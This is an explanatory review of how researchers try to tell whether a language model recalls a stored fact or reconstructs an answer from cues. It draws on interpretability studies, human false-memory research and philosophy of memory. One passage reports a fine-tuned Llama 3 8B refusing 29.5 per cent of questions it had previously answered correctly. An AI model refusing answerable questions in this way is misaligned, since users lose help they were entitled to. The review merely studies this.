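# Distinguishing genuine recall from reconstruction inside language models

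## What it means for a model to recall or reconstruct a fact

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It is trained on an enormous body of writing, and each prediction error leads to small adjustments in the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its predictions. The trained model answers many factual questions correctly without access to a source, even though nobody entered facts into the weights one by one and the model has no table for looking up facts such as birthplaces.

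A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" is right. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model can produce this same output in different ways. It may have stored Lindgren's birthplace during training. Or it may have stored no such fact and produced "Sweden" from the sound of her name, because people with such names tend to be Swedes. Recall is retrieving the specific stored fact, while reconstruction is producing the answer from general regularities, cues or related facts without retrieving that fact.

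The name-based answer "Sweden" is a heuristic one, a confident reconstruction driven by a surface cue. Other reconstructions take more reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a question about the band Oasis whose answer is the Boardwalk. A model without that fact could still infer the answer from others: Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a famous Manchester club in the 1990s, and emerging bands played early gigs there.

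### How an answer arises and whether it is true

These are separate questions, and much of the literature runs them together. All four combinations occur, or could.

Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, correctly completes "Disco Biscuits was created in" with "Philadelphia". Nothing in the band's name points to Philadelphia, so recall is the natural explanation. Recall can also produce false answers. If the training text had repeatedly said that Lindgren came from Denmark, a model that stored and repeated this would be wrong, but it would be retrieving the claim just as faithfully.

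*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates reconstruction with an imagined quiz. Someone says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, which is impressive until you notice that Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the same person says Italian. BERT, a Google model from 2018, gave the same two answers. Both are reconstructions, the first true and the second false, and BERT very likely produced them the same way, by inferring the language from the name. A reconstructed answer that is false or unsupported, and that the model presents as fact, is a confabulation.

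Philosophers of memory have recognized that a confabulation can be true. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, discusses a classification based on accuracy and on retention of information from the original event, and objects that it has no proper place for such cases. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, borrows the case of a patient who has lost access to his own biography but gives his correct age by chance. Bernecker identifies confabulation by its causal history, regardless of whether it is false. Likewise, determining whether a model's answer is recall requires knowing what produced it.

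### The parts and the tools

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; BERT splits "Jean Marais" into "Jean", "Mara" and "is". For each token, the model passes a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 48 layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

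Two kinds of component add to each token's vector. Attention heads move information between tokens, for instance from "Lindgren" to the "in" at the end of the sentence. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token's vector at a time, and much research treats them as the place where stored associations enter. After the top layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A high score for "Sweden" makes it the likely next word.

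Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, born in, Sweden). The subject representation is the vector at the last token of the subject's name. It matters because that token is the first position at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole name.

Three tools recur throughout this research. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors. For example, one could train a probe on the subject representations of thousands of names to predict which ones the model will answer questions about correctly. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the vectors. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, which changes or blocks part of the computation to see how the output changes. If cutting the attention from "in" back to "Astrid Lindgren" leaves "Sweden" as likely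 as before, that route did not matter to the answer. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A detector of reconstruction with an AUROC of 0.9 scores the reconstructed answer above the recalled one in nine random pairs out of ten, while 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Stand-ins for recall

Distinguishing recall from reconstruction requires labelled examples, but nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model recalled it. Researchers instead check whether the answer is correct, whether it stays the same when the question is rephrased, whether it depends on the subject, or whether the fact was in the training data. Each of these checks mislabels some cases where the right label is known.

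*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested BERT and similar models on facts from databases. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, credit that work with the early convention that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". They add that standard philosophical accounts exclude lucky guesses from knowledge, either because a guess is not a belief or because it has no justification. The convention counts such guesses as knowledge. Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name, such as the native language of Tommy Nilsson (Swedish), and the smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2 per cent. The score of a version that received a vector for the person in place of the name fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 per cent, so the deleted questions were easy specifically for a model that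 reads names.

More recent work still has this problem. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rightly has a separate category for questions that are "unknown but answered correctly", but it counts a question as known if at least one of six sampled answers is right, so a single lucky guess is enough to classify it as known. How common lucky answers can be depends on the task. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) gave models with access to tools 64 cases that lacked a needed piece of evidence. Each visible prompt fitted two hidden situations, one where the model's answer would be right and one where it would be wrong. Of the 21 cases that ended in an unsupported answer, ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident.

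Correctness misleads in the other direction too, since a model can get a question wrong and still have the fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist whatever one does to the prompt or the sampling settings from errors on questions that the same model answers correctly in other words, or even in the same words on another try. (It reserves "confabulation" for the persistent kind, a narrower use than the usual one.)

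One test for recall is to ask the same question several ways and trust the answers that stay the same. Saynova and colleagues count a prediction as confident if it appears among the top three for at least five paraphrases. But answers can be stable even when there is no fact to recall. When they tested GPT-2 XL on invented people, it gave Ukraine as the country of citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome" across six paraphrases, and it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Answers about real facts can also be unstable. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B, an open research model, for David Guetta's occupation and got "DJ", but got "actor" when they used his alias, Jack Back. A strict stability test would reject "DJ" as a guess, though the model has probably stored the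 fact and fails to retrieve it from one of the names. In a preliminary check, 23.7 per cent of such name pairs gave inconsistent predictions.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* They blanked out the subject, so that BERT's input specified only that somebody was born somewhere. For more than half of the relations, the distribution of answers without a subject correlated above 0.6 with the distribution with one. They called this guided guessing, in which the wording of the question mostly determines the answer and the subject adjusts it a little. Later researchers conversely treat a strong dependence on the subject as a sign of recall.

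Hiding the name in a prompt and measuring how much the answer's probability drops is a better test of recall than correctness, but the name itself may hint at the answer. GPT-2 XL completes "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy". Hiding the name cuts the model off from any stored fact about Angeli, but it also removes the Italian-sounding name, so a drop in the probability of "Italy" could come from either. The test can also miss a stored fact when the rest of the sentence predicts the answer. After "professionally plays the sport of ice", the word "hockey" is likely whoever the player is, so hiding his name has little effect even if the model has his sport stored.

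The remaining test is whether the fact was in the training data. If it certainly was not, the model cannot have recalled it. Evidence that it was present is less conclusive, because the model could still have produced the answer without recalling it. Most researchers also cannot search the training text of the models they study, so they use Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to what a model is likely to have memorised. Of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found that 816 were about subjects popular enough for memorisation to be likely. For 338 of those 816, they also found a surface cue that could have produced the answer.

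*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) deals with a related problem, that a model may reproduce text from its training data because the text is likely anyway. For an opening p and a continuation s from the training data, it counts s as memorised only if P(s | p), the probability of s after p, is high and the ratio

P(s | p) / P(s)

is high as well. A stock phrase that would fit after almost any opening fails the second condition. On the Lindgren sentence, though, the ratio would not help much. A Swedish-sounding name is part of the opening, and it raises the probability of "Sweden" whether or not the model has the fact.

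Saynova and colleagues built their PRISM datasets by combining the tests, which removes some of the errors. Other researchers test whether at least one suitable context gets the model to produce a fact. Confidence is the most obvious extra test, but it helps less than one would hope. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's predictions for the heights of the real Mount Cook and a fictional Mount Silverhorn. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was only slightly lower for the real mountain (2.14) than for the invented one (2.36).

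There may be a more basic limit on what answers alone can reveal. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a definition plus a cue to the word's form could steer models to real words they had stored, but almost never to made-up ones. This suggests retrieval, but the prompt asked for a real word, and a model that searched its vocabulary for something fitting both the definition and the cue would behave the same way. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the model's internals.

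### Three candidate answers

Suppose a model outputs "Sweden" as the country of both Astrid Lindgren and Torvald Ekmark, a made-up person. Researchers could describe what happens inside the model in three ways, each of which leads to a different prediction about the two names.

On one account, recall and reconstruction are separable mechanisms in different parts of the network. Saynova and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. In their interventions, recalled facts depended heavily on middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, while guesses depended more on the late layers at the end of the sentence. A small classifier given only the intervention results sorted items into recall, heuristic answers, guesses and ordinary non-factual text with 72 to 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by chance. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language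 Models* (2026) adds that false answers to factual questions show weaker coordination between groups of units involved in fact retrieval. This supports the account only indirectly, because the paper compares true answers with false ones, and the retrieval activity was still present in the false ones. If the account is right, some intervention should stop the model from answering "Sweden" for Lindgren but not for Ekmark, and a detector trained on one sort of question should work on others.

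The rival account proposes a single mechanism that receives better or worse information. A model collects whatever it associates with the subject, carries it to the end of the sentence and picks what fits best. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can produce a true answer or a false one, such as that he was born there. The paper's example of a true answer is that he studied in Chicago; he actually taught there, but the point stands. If this account is right, Lindgren and Ekmark should engage the same components, with a weaker signal for Ekmark. A strong but misleading association should look the same internally as a correct memory, and no detector that reads internal states should reliably tell them apart. Cheang and colleagues support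 this view only in part, since they attribute errors about barely known subjects to a different process, but they deny that the internal difference tracks truth.

Then there is the possibility that a single answer is partly recalled and partly reconstructed. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads raised things to do with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others raised countries in general, such as Italy and Spain, with hardly any regard to the subject. Most contributions could not produce the answer alone, and "Italy" won because they added up on it. By analogy one could write

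score("Sweden") = stored fact + sound of the name + "was born in" + everything else

with each term a number. Lindgren and Ekmark would then share several terms, and Lindgren would have one more. Removing any single term should lower the score without always changing the answer. Detector scores should form a continuous spread with no gap in the middle, and "was this recalled?" would have an answer like "mostly".

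The mixture view is compatible with a distinction between recall and reconstruction. Chughtai and colleagues found distinct mechanisms whose outputs combine, so the components could be separable even where the answers are not. Much of the disagreement is about whether "separable" describes parts of the network or whole answers.

### Why the difference matters

Anyone relying on a model can treat its past correct answers as a guide to the next one only if the process that produced them still works for the new question. Someone who had asked BERT about the native languages only of people like Jean Marais would have good reason to trust its answers, but would be misled about Daniel Ceccaldi.

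Developers also want models to decline questions they cannot answer, and training them to do so requires an internal signal that distinguishes those questions from others. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, which are wrong answers that depend little on the subject. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of those that led to associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised that figure to only 33 per cent. The first model also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. If the problem is partly that strong wrong associations use the same internal mechanisms as correct recall, more refusal examples may not fix it.

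Researchers who study how models store facts can also mistake reconstruction for recall, because they usually start from questions the model gets right and assume that it recalled the answers. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 correct completions, a standard set in this research, and found that 510 contained a cue that could have produced the answer without recall. They also ran a common intervention on their own mixture of items, only a third of which were recalled facts. The averaged result still resembled the pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of recall, although two thirds of the items did not clearly show that pattern when tested separately.

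## How people tell true memories from false ones

Psychologists were trying to tell recall from reconstruction in people long before language models existed. A witness who describes a car accident accurately may be remembering it or may be filling in what accidents are usually like, and the description alone doesn't show which. Psychologists have a big advantage in the laboratory, where they choose what people see and so know exactly what there was to remember.

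### Retellings, car crashes and word lists

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, asked English participants to read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story whose events don't follow the logic an English reader would expect. They wrote it down about 15 minutes later, and again after gaps of hours to years. In his book *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett reported that the story became shorter and more English with retelling. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the ghosts tended to disappear. He concluded that people keep a general impression and a few details, and rebuild the rest using a schema, his word for an organised body of past experience.

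Bartlett's method was loose. He retested people when he could get hold of them and printed sample retellings instead of statistics. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, noted that nobody had replicated his result. Their own version, with tests after 15 minutes, one week and six months, did find distortions that grew over time. But earlier researchers had found that people recalled more of a poem or a set of pictures on later tests. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced the conflict mainly to the interval between tests, with recall improving over short intervals and declining over long ones. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett's own book includes several examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall, which he tried to explain with the same schema theory, so his work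 doesn't show that memory is generally wrong.

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For some students, the question used "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" instead. The average estimates ranged from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 40.8 mph for "smashed". The actual speed made much less difference. On average, students estimated 37.7 mph for a crash staged at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one staged at 40 mph.

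Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test whether the wording of a question changes the memory itself or only sways an unsure guess. They showed 150 students a film of a car crash. Fifty were then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, fifty were asked the same question with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the rest. Among students who had guessed 6 to 10 mph, 27 per cent of the "smashed" group reported glass, against 9 per cent of the "hit" group, so the verb seemed to do more than raise the speed estimate. Loftus and Palmer proposed that information from the film and the question had merged into one memory, and that the students could no longer tell which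 parts came from which source.

The glass result doesn't prove that the original memory changed. A student who remembers the word "smashed" could infer when questioned that there must have been glass. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) tested a similar possibility by showing people an event that included an object such as a hammer, then giving some of them a text that called it a screwdriver. When everyone was later asked to choose between a hammer and a wrench, the misled people did about as well as the others. The misleading text apparently hadn't weakened their memory of the hammer.

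James Deese published a simpler test in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). The Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) test uses lists such as "bed, rest, awake", in which every word is associated with a missing word, here "sleep", called the critical lure. People wrote down the lure on 40 per cent of immediate recall tests in the first experiment and 55 per cent in the second, which used longer lists. They were later asked to pick out the words they had heard. From lists they had tried to recall, they accepted 81 per cent of the lures and 79 per cent of the real words.

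These people claimed to remember hearing the lures about as often as the real words, so they weren't just guessing that "sleep" sounded plausible. *True and False DRM Memories* describes a variation in which a man's voice read half the list and a woman's voice read the other half. People could say which voice had spoken the lure, although neither had. The size of the effect depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found that some fooled 60 per cent of people or more, while others fooled far fewer, even though psychologists had built them all to create false memories.

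### The search for a signature in the brain

Brain scans may help distinguish true memories from false ones even when the two feel alike. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes an early study by Schacter and colleagues that used PET, which tracks blood flow. Blood flow rose in frontal, parietal and medial temporal regions both when people recognised list words they had heard and when they falsely recognised lures, which they hadn't heard. But one area on the left side of the brain that processes sound was more active for the real words than for the lures. According to the sensory reactivation hypothesis, which came out of this finding, a true memory brings back some of the sensory processing of the original event, and a false memory has less to bring back.

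Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A Sensory Signature That Distinguishes True from False Memories*, compared true and false memories of abstract shapes. People studied a set of shapes and then, in an fMRI scanner, judged whether each test shape was old or new. The test shapes were either old, new but similar to the old ones, or entirely new. Early visual areas, which process simple features such as edges, were more active when people correctly accepted an old shape than when they wrongly accepted a similar one. Later visual areas were active for "old" answers whether or not those answers were right.

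People apparently could not use this signal, since they answered "old" whether their recognition was true or false. Slotnick and Schacter's further analysis suggested that the early difference was priming, a change in how the brain processes something it has processed before, which needs no awareness. If a probe finds a similar signal inside a language model, the model may likewise not use it when answering.

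Later findings have been less consistent. *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a legal review, describes the support for sensory reactivation as mixed and the overlap between true and false memories as considerable. It also covers a study in which people answered questions about a documentary a week after watching it. For accurate statements, certain brain areas were more strongly coupled when people answered correctly, but for made-up statements there was no such difference. *Disentangling False Memories* cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Kurkela and Dennis, who pooled 28 fMRI studies to look for regions that are consistently active during false memories. They found some, mainly in frontal and parietal cortex, but these regions aren't much use for detecting false memories if they are also active during true ones.

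Even a solid difference between averages may say little about a single memory. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that early visual activity averages 10 units for true memories and 8 for false ones, and that individual readings scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 4. With 200 memories of each kind, the gap between the averages is five times its standard error, so nobody would doubt that it is real. But if the readings follow normal distributions, a detector that relies on them manages only

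AUROC = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.5 / 1.41) ≈ 0.64

where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That isn't far above guessing. Collecting more memories makes the averages more precise but leaves the overlap exactly where it was.

Combining activity from many brain areas can help detect what people believe they remember, but so far it has done little to detect whether they are right. Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010) trained classifiers on patterns of brain activity recorded while people judged whether they had seen a face before. The classifiers were good at detecting whether a person thought they had seen a face, but when the researchers held that judgment constant, the classifiers could barely detect whether the person had actually seen it.

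### How people judge their own memories

Marcia Johnson and her colleagues argue that people work out where a memory came from, a process they call source monitoring. In their account, people judge a memory by its qualities because it has no label marking it as seen, heard or imagined. Memories of real events tend to include more colour, sound and place, while memories of imagined events retain more trace of the effort of imagining. Most of these judgments are quick and automatic, but some are deliberate, as when somebody realises that they can't have met a friend in Rome in a year they never left home. The process fails when something imagined or suggested has the qualities of a real event, as with the lure that people remembered hearing in a particular voice.

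Another approach divides recognition into recollection, which brings back details of an event, and familiarity, the bare sense of having met something before. Recognising a face on the bus without any idea who it belongs to is familiarity without recollection. Andrew Yonelinas, the psychologist best known for this view, treats recollection as something that either happens or doesn't, and familiarity as a matter of degree. In his model,

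P("old" | studied word) = R + (1 − R) × F

where R is the chance of recollecting the word and F is the chance that its familiarity passes the person's threshold. If R is 0.4 and F is 0.5, people accept a studied word 70 per cent of the time. A lure that is just as familiar but offers nothing to recollect still gets through 50 per cent of the time.

DRM lures don't fit the simple version of this model well, since people claim to recollect them. Researchers also dispute whether two processes are necessary. Critics have fitted much of the same data with a single graded memory strength, and John Wixted has proposed that people add up two graded signals. These three positions resemble the three accounts of language models described earlier. Decades of recognition data haven't settled the dispute for people, which is a reason to doubt that answers and confidence scores alone will settle it for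 models.

People can also judge whether they know something before they have produced it. Joseph Hart showed in 1965 that people who fail to recall an answer can predict, better than chance, whether they would recognise it. Reder and Ritter (1992) found evidence that such judgments come from the familiarity of the question rather than from checking whether the answer is in storage. They showed people arithmetic problems and gave them under a second to choose between retrieving the answer and working it out. People chose retrieval more often as problems were repeated. They also tended to choose it when familiar pairs of numbers appeared with a different operation, even though they had no stored answer to these new problems from the experiment.

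Asher Koriat (1993) proposed that people judge whether they know something by whatever fragments of it come to mind. He had them memorise strings of four letters, recall as many letters as they could, and rate their chance of recognising the full string. The more letters people produced, the more confident they were, even when the letters were wrong. The feeling of knowing is a decent guide in practice because most of the letters people come up with are right, but it doesn't help them tell correct fragments from incorrect ones. Reder's and Koriat's accounts are compatible, since a question can feel familiar before any fragments come to mind, and both allow for a strong feeling of knowing in someone who doesn't have the answer. Any measure of a feeling of knowing in a model could likewise be high when the model doesn't have the answer.

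People sometimes fail to recall words that are still in their memory. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) gave students lists of words grouped into categories, then gave only some of them the category names during the test. Those students recalled far more words. When the others later got the category names too, they recalled words they had just missed. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. *Knowing Without Naming* applies this distinction to models by testing whether they can pick out a word they failed to produce from decoys that resemble it in spelling or meaning.

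A familiar case is having a word on the tip of your tongue. Brown and McNeill (1966) read out definitions of rare words, such as "sextant", and questioned people who felt they were about to get the word. These people guessed the first letter correctly more than half the time and often came up with words that sounded similar, so they had retrieved part of the word. But the feeling doesn't prove that. Bennett Schwartz later asked people questions that had no correct answer, and some still reported that the answer was on the tip of their tongue.

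Brain damage can impair people's ability to check their memories while leaving many of the memories in place. Morris Moscovitch described a patient who had been married for over 30 years but said it was about four months. The patient also said that he had four children, and correctly gave the eldest's age as 32. When the interviewer asked how he had managed this in four months, he said they were adopted. He was not trying to deceive anyone. He had retrieved some true facts and one false one, and made up another to reconcile them. Moscovitch attributes such cases to a failure to search memory properly and check the results. Armin Schnider puts more weight on a failure to suppress real memories that have nothing to do with the present. If he is right, some of what doctors call confabulation is accurate recall of memories that are irrelevant to the patient's current situation.

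### Whether remembering requires a trace

All this research assumes that there is a fact of the matter about whether someone is remembering. Philosophers disagree about what that fact is.

Martin and Deutscher (1966) argue in *Remembering* that an accurate account of something one has experienced may still not be a memory. The experience has to leave a trace in the person, and that trace has to help produce the account. In one of their cases, a man tells a friend about an accident and then loses all memory of it in a second accident. The friend tells him the story. The man later forgets this conversation but can still describe the first accident, sincerely and correctly. The first accident caused his description, but he isn't remembering it, because the causal chain ran through his friend instead of through a trace the experience left in him.

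The definition of recall as retrieval of a stored fact is a causal one of this sort. It has the same main problem as Martin and Deutscher's theory, which is that remembered accounts mix material from many sources. Bartlett's readers drew on the story, other stories and general knowledge. It is unclear how much has to come from the original experience for the result to count as remembering. Martin and Deutscher's followers can say that the trace only has to contribute something, but then a retelling based almost entirely on schemas would count. And if the brain stores many events in the same set of connections, there may be no separate trace of the accident.

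In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian argues that to remember is to imagine an event from one's past with a system that does this reliably. The result usually draws on information from the event itself but doesn't have to. On this view, remembering last summer's holiday and imagining next summer's are the same kind of activity, and a confabulation is faulty because it comes from an unreliable process. As evidence, Michaelian can point to patients with amnesia who also struggle to imagine their own future, and to the large overlap between the brain areas involved in remembering the past and imagining the future.

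This theory handles mixed sources well but has trouble with the man in the accident. If the man's memory system is generally reliable, Michaelian has to count him as remembering the crash, even though it looks as though he has just learned about it a second time. Sarah Robins raises a related difficulty about DRM errors. People wrongly recall "sleep" and not "needle" because they have retained something from the list, so explaining even the error requires referring to what they retained. Michaelian can reply that he accepts that people retain information and denies only that remembering an event requires information from that event.

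Which of these theories to apply to a language model depends on what one wants to know. BERT's answer that Jean Marais spoke French came from a rule about names that is usually right for people called Jean. Someone who only wants answers that are usually right could follow Michaelian and ask how reliable the rule is. But correcting a false fact by editing the model's weights requires Martin and Deutscher's question of whether the answer depends on the stored fact, because otherwise the edit won't correct the answer.

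### The word-list test on language models

Two groups gave the DRM test to language models in 2025 and came to opposite conclusions. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) put 12 lists of words in the first message of a conversation, then asked 168 questions, one at a time, about whether a particular word had been on the lists. It tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, using 30 variations of the prompt. The larger models rejected at least 98.9 per cent of the lures, whereas people accept about 70 per cent.

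Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words on eight themes, then tested it on 48 words. GPT-4.1 accepted every word it had studied and 11.4 per cent of the lures, or about one of the eight lures from the lists it had seen. They describe this result as highly consistent with the human effect, but it is hard to see why when the model accepted so few lures. Two small open models accepted none.

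The designs differ, but the results are similar. A newer and larger study does find a substantial effect. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 open models and compared them with people from an earlier experiment.

| Study | Who took the test | Lures accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Three larger models | 0 to 1.1% | 0% |
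| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Cao, Schooler and Zafarani | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% (all unstudied words) |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 open models | 45.1% | 28.7% |
| Hou and colleagues | People | 76.5% | 30.8% |

Qwen2 7B accepted many lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often (last column), so it was bad at the task. Only 21 of the 54 models accepted studied words significantly more often than unstudied ones. Among those 21, the gap between the acceptance rates for lures and unrelated words was nearly as large as in people. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that de Langis and colleagues reported. Model size doesn't obviously explain the difference, since most of the models with 27 billion parameters or more in the newer study also showed some lure effect.

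Cao, Schooler and Zafarani have better evidence of a human-like error elsewhere in their paper. They gave GPT-4.1 pairs of made-up objects and locations to study, then tested it on those pairs and on new pairs made from the same parts. The model wrongly accepted 16.9 per cent of the new pairs when each part had appeared in only one studied pair, and 52.5 per cent when each had appeared in 20. It still accepted at least 97 per cent of the studied pairs. Repetition had made the parts familiar, and that familiarity was enough for the model to accept many of the false pairs.

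In all of these experiments the material was in the prompt, where a transformer can access every word. This is a bit like giving a person the DRM test with the list still on the desk. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were close to perfect on ten memory tasks of this kind. Every model could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Good performance on such tasks is no evidence that a model can tell recalled facts from reconstructed ones when the facts are in its weights.

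In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can no longer look back at the list. Hybrid models keep two records of a prompt. One is a cache with an entry for each token, which attention can search, and the other is a recurrent state, a summary that stays the same size however long the prompt gets. The researchers had models read a DRM list, then deleted one of the records before asking about it. With both records in place, the models accepted no lures. With only the summary, Qwen3.5-4B kept the list's theme but lost its words. It accepted 87 per cent of the lures and 10 per cent of unrelated words, and in separate tests, also with only the summary, it couldn't look up a single item from a list or dictionary.

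Deleting a record puts a model into a state that doesn't occur in normal use, which could itself cause errors. Not every model showed the pattern, either. With only the searchable cache, Falcon-H1-7B accepted most of the lures and most of the unrelated words, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29 per cent of the lures whichever record was deleted. Still, similar errors occur in systems that store only meaning. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) represents words as vectors and accepts any test word that lies close enough to a studied one. When the threshold was set to reject every unrelated word, 58.3 per cent of the lures were still accepted. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports the same figure for a vector database, and zero for language models that reasoned explicitly about the list.

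### From remembered events to stored facts

Nearly all of the human experiments concern episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. The facts in a model's weights are more like semantic memory, which is general knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, that people usually have without remembering how or when they learned it.

Source monitoring therefore doesn't transfer easily to language models. People can ask whether a memory includes the look of the room or the sound of a voice, but a model that learned Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from hundreds of documents has no single scene to recall. Models also have no obvious counterpart to the sensory signature. A stored fact may leave some other trace that a guess doesn't, but nothing in the brain research suggests what that trace would be.

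The work on cues and familiarity transfers better to language models because it also covers general knowledge, for which people have feelings of knowing and tip-of-the-tongue states. For people and models alike, failing to produce a fact is weak evidence that it isn't stored. The DRM error also has a natural equivalent in models. People who study words like "bed" and "rest" falsely remember seeing "sleep" because the words are associated, and a model can similarly draw a false conclusion about Barack Obama from his real association with Chicago.

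The psychologists' control over the material is the hardest thing to reproduce. Roediger and McDermott knew that "sleep" wasn't on the list because they had written the list. The equivalent for stored facts would be to train a model on a known set of facts with one left out, then ask for the missing fact.

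## Why storing facts in shared weights blurs recall and reconstruction

A database stores Astrid Lindgren's birthplace in its own row, and a search for someone who isn't in the table returns nothing. A neural network stores all its facts in the same weights, and multiplying a vector by those weights always produces some output, whether or not the network learned anything about the subject. An unknown name can therefore produce the same sort of output as a known one, even in the simplest mathematical model of this kind of storage.

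### A memory made of one matrix

Suppose each subject i has a vector kᵢ, its key, and the answer about that subject has a vector vᵢ, its value. A linear associative memory stores N facts by adding them all into a single matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

To look something up, one multiplies W by a query vector q. Each stored fact then contributes its value, scaled by how much its key overlaps with the query:

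Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + v_N(k_N·q)

The dot product kᵢ·q measures overlap. If the keys are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and any two are at right angles, a stored key kⱼ has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with every other key. All terms but one then vanish, and the memory returns the stored value with a strength of exactly 1, giving Wkⱼ = vⱼ.

The numbers in this example are invented. The memory has three dimensions and holds two people, Lindgren with key k₁ = (1, 0, 0) and someone else with key k₂ = (0, 1, 0). Both values have length 1. The last two queries are for people it has never stored.

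| Query | Output | Strength if v₁ and v₂ are orthonormal | Strength if both answers are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), stored | v₁ | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8), unseen | 0.6v₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0), unseen | 0.8v₁ + 0.6v₂ | 1 | 1.4 |

The query (0.6, 0, 0.8) points mostly in a direction that no stored key uses, and it returns a weak copy of Lindgren's answer. A detector that flagged any output weaker than 0.9 would catch it. The query (0.8, 0.6, 0) combines two people's stored keys. If the two people have different answers, it returns a blend as strong as a stored fact, though a detector could still pick up that neither answer reaches 1. If both people are from Sweden, it returns "Sweden" with a strength of 1.4, which is stronger than the output for Lindgren's own key.

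That last case is the simplest form of the name heuristic. The invented name Torvald Ekmark resembles the names of real Swedes, so the answers stored for them add together. The effect grows with the number of neighbours. A query of length 1 that overlaps equally with n orthonormal keys, all with the same answer, returns that answer with strength √n, so a name that resembled 100 stored Swedes equally would return "Sweden" with strength 10. Weak output can therefore reveal an unknown subject, but an unknown subject that looks familiar can still produce strong output.

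### How real transformers differ

In d dimensions, at most d keys can be at right angles to one another. If every fact needed such a key, a matrix as wide as GPT-2 XL's residual stream (1,600 dimensions) would be full after 1,600 facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the same matrix can hold roughly d² facts if the keys point in random directions and the memory only has to rank the right answer first. At GPT-2 XL's width, that is about 2.6 million facts before a logarithmic correction.

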